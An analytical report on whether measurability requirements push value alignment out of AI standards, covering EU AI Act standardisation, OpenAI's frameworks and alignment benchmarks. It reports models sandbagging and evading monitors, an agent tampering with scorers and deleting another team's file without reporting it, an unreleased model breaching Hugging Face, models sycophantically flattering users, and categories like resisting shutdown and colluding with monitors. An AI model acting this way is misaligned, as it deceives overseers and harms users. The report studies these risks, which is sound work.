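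Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In the opening letter (2025), Anjinho argued that standards bodies make discretionary choices that go beyond technical ones. In a second letter (2026), Anjinho asked to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to make these bodies more transparent. The decision of November 25, 2026 is summarized in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome on November 27.

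The dispute over access matters here because the unreleased files hold the evidence that would settle whether requiring measurable metrics pushes value alignment out of the standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest can require the release of harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as covering only standards it has already cited, and says that releasing drafts, expert contributions and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On that reading, the public is entitled to see a finished standard, but not to find out whether anyone proposed a limit on manipulation or, if the committee rejected one, why.

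### Consensus, membership or metrics

Accuracy and bias have many metrics, so a shortage of metrics explains little about them, but it explains more about robustness and manipulation. Bisconti and Galisai say that the potential for manipulation depends on context and needs scenario-based tests rather than a single score. They also say that such tests are inherently difficult to write precisely enough for independent laboratories to reach similar results.

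The Commission told the committee to let providers select their own metrics, so the committee's membership can't explain that basic design. Membership may well affect how much freedom providers get, however. A requirement to "justify" a metric could mean writing a paragraph of prose or comparing the metric with three alternatives, and companies have an obvious interest in the less demanding version.

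The lack of agreement better explains the missing thresholds, but it can take two forms. Experts may disagree about how many false alarms a melanoma app should be allowed. Or they may agree on a threshold for melanoma apps and another for exam grading, but be unable to set one that suits both. Standards for individual sectors would remove only the second difficulty. If those standards eventually set thresholds, that will suggest the main obstacle was having one standard cover many sectors.

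Most of the pattern seems to come from how the EU divides the work. Legislators state the protected values, a committee writes methods, companies choose levels, and authorities and courts judge the result. Under this division, a committee would leave many value choices open even if it had perfect metrics and no industry members. Verifiability still affects how the standards express values, because it favours documented choices over statements of principle.

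### The case for technical standards

Defenders of this arrangement argue that checkable requirements protect people better than vague ones. In Bisconti and Galisai's view, a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. Suppose an inspector suspects that the melanoma app misses too many cancers. If the only requirement is an "appropriate level of accuracy", the inspector first has to argue about what that means. If a standard required the company to record its tests, its results for different groups of patients and its reasons for accepting them, the inspector could see within a day that nobody had tested the app on dark skin.

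Bisconti and Galisai also show that a standard can cover misalignment without measuring it. They propose that providers analyse scenarios based on known kinds of failure, including reward hacking, which is what the circling boat did. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, a standard could require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. They claim only that this would let people compare systems and hold providers to what they have said, not that it would solve AI safety.

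A related defence is that a technical committee should not settle questions of rights. Engineers and company representatives have no democratic mandate to decide how much unequal treatment society should tolerate, and a court can weigh the circumstances of a case. The presumption of conformity doesn't remove the duty to comply with the law. The European Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard that falls short of the law.

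This is a persuasive reason not to put a general definition of fairness into a standard. It is less persuasive as a description of what happens in practice, because courts act late and one case at a time, as OSHA does under its general duty clause. The presumption may also make such cases harder to win, depending largely on how much of the requirement Annex Z says the accuracy standard covers. If the standard covers only how companies choose and declare metrics, an authority can still argue freely that a given level of accuracy is too low. If it covers the whole requirement, a company that followed every step can claim that the law presumes its level to be appropriate, even though nobody outside the company ever judged it.

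### Late standards and a proposed reform

Marcelin notes that late standards were one of the reasons for delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for the standards, in April 2025, and the second, in August 2025. The Commission then proposed that the rules should apply only once standards and other support were ready, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The amending law of 2026 instead sets fixed dates. The rules for listed uses, originally due in August 2026, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

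This deferral is broader than the claim describes, because it covers duties that are easy to verify, such as keeping logs, along with those that aren't. A shortage of agreed methods postponed duties that legislators had already adopted, which shows how much influence a voluntary standard can have. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The Commission's request expires on February 28, 2027, so it may need another extension.

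Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write the rules itself, as "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity. The grounds for doing so include standards being late or not sufficiently addressing concerns about fundamental rights. The legislators evidently foresaw that a committee might produce a technically sound standard that neglected rights. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to use this power at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

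By early October 2026 the Commission had published a proposal to replace the 2012 regulation that governs how it requests and reviews European standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. The proposal still needs the approval of Parliament and the member states. Neither a new regulation nor common specifications would supply the judgment that the accuracy standard seems likely to leave out. Officials who set a limit for the melanoma app would no longer need JTC 21's agreement, but they would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer found.

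## Company safety frameworks

A company that writes its own safety framework doesn't need a committee's agreement, so a lack of consensus between parties can't explain what it leaves out. OpenAI also explains its omissions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its rules for dangerous abilities, requires a risk to be measurable before the company will track it. This is closer to the measurability requirement in the claim than anything in the ISO, NIST or EU texts.

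### The five criteria

The framework covers abilities of advanced models that could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI makes an ability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates is:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build a test, or take over an existing one, for abilities that "closely track" how likely that harm is to become possible.
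3. **Severe.** There is a plausible account of how the ability would cause harm on the scale defined above.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 and no advanced AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Under OpenAI's definition of "measurable", the test need not exist yet, as long as OpenAI could build it, but it has to measure a capability. Deceiving people is a tendency, so on a literal reading even an excellent test of how often a model deceives its users would not meet the criterion.

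OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and at Critical it needs them during development too.

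### What OpenAI put on the research list

Abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria become "Research Categories". There are five:

| Research category | What the model would do | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long attack without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
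| Sandbagging | Perform differently on tests than in real use, which makes the tests invalid | Find a test that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage controls | Require safeguards that withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
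| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create such a threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI moved only nuclear risk and the two kinds of autonomy down from the first version's tracked list. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards had never been tracked, so OpenAI raised their status, if anything. These two are the only categories OpenAI defines partly by behaviour, as "ability and propensity", and both are outside the tracked list.

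That fits the claim, but OpenAI gives two reasons for putting an ability on the research list. The ability may need more study before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it may cause no direct harm and matter only because it could defeat the safeguards against something else. Sandbagging, such as a model hiding its hacking skill in a test, fits either reason, and it does no harm until someone relies on the test result. OpenAI doesn't specify which reason applies to which category.

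OpenAI tests every covered model for the tracked abilities before release, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of its leaders, reviews the results. For the five research categories, it instead promises to work out how the harm could happen, improve the measurements and publish summaries "where feasible". None of these categories has a threshold that would stop a release. OpenAI has deferred them without setting a date, but it has committed to developing the missing tests, which NIST did not do for misalignment.

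OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has since reported results on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in evaluations. When testers pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without being detected. It was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI still released Astra, noting that testers had mostly told the model to hide and that it broke fewer restrictions than Sol in other tests. The decision may have been sound, but it rested on judgment, because sandbagging now had a metric but still had no threshold.

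### Nuclear weapons

The criteria also keep some risks other than model behaviour off the tracked list. Few harms are more severe than those from nuclear weapons, but OpenAI moved these weapons to the research list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and it tests the refusals.

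Nuclear risk probably failed the measurability criterion, although OpenAI doesn't say which criterion it failed. If so, requiring measurability does lower the priority of some risks, but it can affect physical dangers as readily as questions of values. Secrecy also makes nuclear risk hard to measure, and better measurement science wouldn't change that.

Autonomy is a less clear case. OpenAI explains that its "threat models", or accounts of how the harm would occur, are not mature enough. A company can lack such an account even when it has a good test of how long a model can work alone.

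### Value alignment as a safeguard

Value alignment is in the *Preparedness Framework* by name, but OpenAI lists it among the safeguards and not among the risks. Once an ability is dangerous enough, OpenAI considers two ways it could lead to disaster: a malicious user could exploit the model, or a misaligned model could do the harm by itself. To deal with a misaligned model, the company has to support one or more of five claims:

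- The model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- The model applies human values in new situations without instructions, and shows few signs of deception or scheming. This is the claim that OpenAI calls "Value Alignment".
- The model reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems detect harmful actions and stop them.
- The system's design denies the model the access it would need.

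To check value alignment, OpenAI suggests having testers build situations meant to get the model to misbehave, and confirming that past use shows no significant failures. The framework sets no passing score for these checks, though OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a threshold for every safeguard it adopts. The framework therefore uses measurement to check safeguards but does not require it before considering misalignment.

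This relocation has two weaknesses. First, the framework's table of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment at High only for cybersecurity, and only for large-scale use inside the company. A model that is good at manipulating people but poor at hacking would not trigger the requirement, though the possible response to long-range autonomy would extend it to every tracked category. Second, because one claim can be enough, OpenAI could rely on confining the model and never show that its values are good. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the second version much better than the first, which had a single sentence on alignment, but "totally inadequate" on misalignment. One of its complaints is that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that a safeguard works.

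OpenAI has since done more than the text requires. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

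OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, with nearby security systems as bait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A score of zero is weak evidence about rare failures, however. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI's safety overview reports that in a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

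By the time of Astra's release, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. OpenAI added it within weeks of an embarrassing failure that showed the need for it, much as the FDA commissioned a way to classify suicidal thoughts only after a warning sign appeared in the data.

Some of the newer measures are process requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should document a structured case for safety before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for its results. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, would evaluate the company's safeguards and its models' alignment.

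OpenAI may soon replace the five criteria. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical in hacking, and OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, still under the second version. The company was already rewriting the document by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no third version seems to have appeared by early December.

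### Why persuasion left the framework

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion and set thresholds for it. The second version removed persuasion and didn't put it on the research list either. OpenAI's stated reason is that the framework deals with risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI therefore removed persuasion because of severity, and doesn't mention measurability. Measurability would have been a weak reason, since researchers can measure persuasion by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation.

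The severity argument is open to doubt. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described a model whose content is "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. Such a model could presumably get thousands of people killed. OpenAI's criterion requires only a plausible account of severe harm, and the old threshold seems to provide one.

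OpenAI argues more convincingly that many of these risks need remedies from society, such as labels showing where a video came from. Mowshowitz accepts that such remedies are necessary but doubts they would help against the most persuasive models.

OpenAI now handles persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec forbids manipulating political views, its usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate influence operations. These measures address how people use a model and how it should behave, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

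### The same models under outside rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework for its most advanced models, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike the first, OpenAI wrote this one to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Comparing the two frameworks is useful because they come from the same company and cover many of the same models.

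The new framework covers several behavioural risks that OpenAI doesn't track in the *Preparedness Framework*:

- manipulation, including influence operations and election interference
- misalignment with human intent or values, as a cause of people losing control of a model
- deception and evasion of monitoring
- a model that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down
- autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it

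OpenAI's new framework includes manipulation, although OpenAI admits that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess it, so a better metric can't explain the inclusion. The changes are in what counts as harm and who decides. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also had to take outside rules into account, including the EU code, which names manipulation as a risk that companies must address.

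Measurement does affect what OpenAI says about each risk once it is in the document. OpenAI defines three detailed tiers of danger for hacking but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor use after release. Loss of control has three tiers, but apart from self-improvement these are exploratory too. At the middle tier, a model can reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods. The tier is defined by ability, so a model that could deceive its developers but never does would be in the same tier as one that does so constantly.

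This suggests that legal pressure got manipulation into the framework, but the lack of a good test left it with weaker rules than those for hacking. That partly supports the claim. Measurability seems to have less effect on whether a framework includes a risk than on whether it sets definite requirements for that risk.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with policies of this kind. Not all of the companies use OpenAI's test.

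OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework of early 2025. Meta's framework has no separate requirement that a risk be measurable, though it does ask for threat scenarios that Meta can simulate. It has versions of the other four criteria. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation or misalignment. Google DeepMind has no comparable measurability test. It added an approach to deceptive AI systems to its framework in February 2025 and a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

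Anthropic's treatment of manipulation comes closest to supporting the claim that requiring measurable metrics pushes value alignment out of safety standards. Its October 2024 policy recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Like OpenAI, Anthropic treated misalignment as something to address once another ability becomes dangerous. If a model could automate AI research, the policy required a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals.

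Meta left out both properties without an explicit measurability test, and Google DeepMind addressed both while the science was immature. A company's view of which harms belong in its safety framework therefore seems to matter at least as much as its metrics. Companies revise these frameworks often, so newer versions may differ.

### Values in the Model Spec

OpenAI addresses values mainly in the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI describes the revision as part of its work on value alignment.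 Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

None of these values had to be measurable. OpenAI has said that the Spec also contains commitments that "go beyond directly measurable model behavior", such as what it intends when it trains a model. Without a measurability requirement, the Spec can be vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in a hard case. They would also make poor test questions, since good and mediocre models would both get them right.

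OpenAI enforces the Spec mainly by training its models to follow it and testing them with prompts for each principle. It hasn't set a minimum level of compliance for releasing a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI kept selling those models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, it isn't supposed to release a model that reaches High without adequate safeguards.

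The *Preparedness Framework* is less binding than that contrast suggests, because OpenAI also judges its own compliance with it. OpenAI's chief executive can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse them. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly discloses the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

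The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that level for Astra, it paused only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI may find it harder to depart from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, because it wrote that document to fulfil legal duties and regulators have a reason to hold the company to it.

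A chatbot that flattered every user would violate OpenAI's Model Spec, but it could pass all the capability tests that the *Preparedness Framework* requires before release. The main safeguard against releasing it would be OpenAI's promise to let behavioural problems block a launch, which the company made after withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o.

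## Studies of whether alignment can be measured

OpenAI can keep its promise to let behavioural problems block a launch only if its testers can detect those problems. The claim that metrics push value alignment out of standards depends on such testing being mostly impossible. Whether it is depends on what counts as a feasible metric. For a standard, an outside tester should be able to run the measurement within weeks and get roughly the same result twice, and there should be good evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity). Measurements of some behaviours now come close to meeting both conditions, but measurements of human values in general do not.

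### Cheating on tasks

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests. One test's score, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

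| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too wide to be chance, but the test is much less reliable at separating models with similar scores. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so if a standard allowed cheating in at most 5% of runs, this result would not show whether the model complied. More repeats would narrow the interval.

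The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A customer could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for that kind of task, but the second model might cheat on any task.

Testers also need a reliable way to spot cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions. The institute checked the monitor against cases people had identified, and it treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. All five models in its hacking tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested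 for cheating cheated*. When testers asked the models afterwards, they said the cheating was wrong in less than half of cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces the dependence on judges by planting shortcuts in coding tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but it may miss shortcuts that the tester never thought of.

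Cheating also depends heavily on an agent's surroundings, which is a harder problem for measurement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions and were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

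A test on a single agent could therefore badly understate how much the same model cheats in a team. Fuel-consumption tests have a similar problem. A car uses more fuel in traffic than on an open road, so regulators prescribe the driving conditions. A standard could likewise prescribe the tasks, the team and the number of repeats. With those fixed, a measure of cheating passes the feasibility test reasonably well. If a committee couldn't agree on a limit, it could still require developers to publish the score, which ISO's drafting rules allow for complex products outside health and safety.

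### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is harder to test than cheating because the test requires human participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows each human group's effect compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

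| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The two columns add up to an effect of about 13 or 14 points for the AI in every row, even though the rows come from three separate studies, which is good evidence of reliability. The method can also rank models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

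However, a committee would probably want to limit manipulation, and persuasion is a poor proxy for it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. Both can produce the same score in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and that participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. A chatbot that invents its facts could therefore score the same as one that gets them right. A test for manipulation would at least have to check the facts as well as measure the change in opinion, and it would still miss manipulation that relies on selected truths.

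The effect also shrinks with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So whether a model passes could depend on when the effect is measured.

Whether the tester measures opinions or actions also matters. In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on what people did. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, in which case a test of opinions would poorly predict petition signatures, donations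 or votes.

Covert influence is closest to what most people mean by manipulation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation

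Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people can't be forced to sit through a chatbot's argument.

The small effect is reassuring, but it makes covert persuasion hard to test. By a common rule of thumb, a tester comparing yes-or-no answers in two groups needs about 90 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 21 percentage points, and about 40,000 in each to detect a difference of 1 point. Taking people's earlier answers into account lowers these numbers, but a developer would still have to recruit thousands of people and wait two months, and it might have replaced the model by then.

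In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. If so, scores from those studies predict little about actual harm. The argument isn't conclusive, because an effect of a point or two would be hard to notice among the many other influences on an election. Persuasive ability in a set conversation therefore passes the test, but manipulation doesn't yet.

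### Flattery in long acquaintance

Researchers have several competing tests for sycophancy, and most give the chatbot no information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested chatbots that had this information, using two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user tended to make it agree more, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even after reading material unrelated to any real user. Models adopted more of a user's viewpoint only when the earlier conversations revealed it.

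A chatbot could pass a test for flattery when it is new and start flattering its regular users two weeks later. Testers could supply made-up user histories, which anyone could reuse, but these may not have the same effect as real ones. Real histories contain private conversations that developers can't give to every auditor.

Outsiders already run some tests of this kind. Gray Swan scores Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests. An auditor with access to the private questions could repeat these tests, but the sycophancy score would still reflect one particular idea of flattery.

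### What existing benchmarks cover

A committee needs tests for everything on its list, including properties that researchers haven't found interesting. Two projects compared published benchmarks with European rules. COMPL-AI (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, linked the AI Act's six general principles to 27 benchmarks and ran the benchmarks on twelve language models. The models had shortcomings in robustness, safety and fairness. The researchers also found areas where concrete tests were poorly developed or missing.

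*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match about 195,000 questions from popular benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's code of practice. More than half of the relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make things up. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replicating or developing AI autonomously.

This strongly supports the premise for loss of control, at least in 2025. But the study's benchmarks are mostly questions and answers, which are a poor way to find out whether an agent evades oversight. To find that out, a tester has to give the agent work and observe it. Gray Swan does this in its cheating test, which it classes under loss of control, so the gap has started to close.

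*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 170 use fixed prompts to test for risks their designers had already defined, such as toxic language. Only two test for risks that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 state which risks they leave out, so someone reading a good score often can't tell what it doesn't cover.

Most of the benchmarks also don't measure how bad a failure is. In 166 of them, the main result is the share of replies that pass or fail. By that count, a chatbot that insults ten people gets the same score as one that helps ten people make a poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Khlaaf's method of rating risks by severity and likelihood needs information that most safety benchmarks don't collect.

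Nor does a failure rate show how often users meet the failure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests.

An older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% sexual content. Yu and colleagues' formula gives about 11 answered requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. (They print a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.) Exposure differs by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates look similar. But one answer about self-harm may do far more damage, so the higher exposure doesn't show that sexual content is the greater danger.

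### When a safety score measures something else

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness, shows how a benchmark can lose construct validity. It has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular myths. For example, a model loses the point if it warns of arthritis when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot.

To answer correctly, a model must have learned that the arthritis story is a myth and must tell the user so. A model that repeats the myth gets the same mark whether it hasn't learned the truth or is dishonestly trying to please the user. Training on more text teaches models more facts, so their scores can rise without any change in their honesty.

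In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, then checked how closely its results on many safety benchmarks correlated with that score. TruthfulQA and many other safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Sycophancy tests didn't, which suggests that they measure something else. When the correlation is strong, a developer could improve the safety score merely by building a more capable model. The test may still be valid, since more capable models might really be safer.

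A better design can separate honesty from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. A false statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief. Larger models gave more accurate answers but weren't more honest. The researchers made honesty, a behavioural property that sounds vague, measurable by defining it more narrowly.

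Test results are harder to interpret if models can recognize that they are being tested. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety tests. A good score may therefore show only that a model behaves well in tests. A model could also behave worse in tests than in real use, if it takes risks because it treats the situation as unreal.

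This problem also occurs outside AI. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. European regulators still treated emissions as measurable, and they kept the limits and added tests on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, although that finds some failures only after they have reached users.

### Conformity with a written set of values

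Conformity with a written text is easier to measure than conformity with unstated wishes. Großmann, who is sceptical of alignment in general, accepts that it is testable in principle if the target is fixed in advance. If testers choose the target afterwards, they can call almost any bad outcome "unintended", and the charge of misalignment becomes impossible to refute. OpenAI fixes the target first when it tests models against its Model Spec, as do Chang and colleagues when they rank models against a constitution.

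The written specification then has to settle which answer is right. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios they wrote to force a choice between two legitimate values. The models' responses diverged sharply in more than 70,000 scenarios, and this divergence was a good predictor of flaws in the specifications, such as principles that conflict or leave a case open. The AI judges that decided whether a reply complied with OpenAI's specification agreed only moderately with each other.

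A recently widowed user might show a chatbot a clumsy poem about their late spouse and ask what it thinks. Under OpenAI's text, the chatbot should be both honest and caring, but two sensible judges could disagree about how much criticism is right. Better measurement won't resolve this disagreement, because the text doesn't specify how to balance honesty and care. Adding hard cases like this one therefore makes a test more informative but makes its scores less stable.

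No test can certify that a model will follow the text on every input. Großmann collects mathematical results showing that, for simple neural networks, deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, no general method can exist. These worst-case results don't rule out proofs about restricted systems or ordinary sampling. But if a model breaks the text in one conversation out of a million, testers who sample conversations will probably never see it, while a service with a billion conversations a day will produce a thousand violations daily.

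*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* compares this situation with clinical trials, which can't cover every patient either but still make claims about a drug much easier to check. Trials are valuable partly because they are repeated independently, which is rare in alignment research. In the paper's pilot, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its main claim, but with such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

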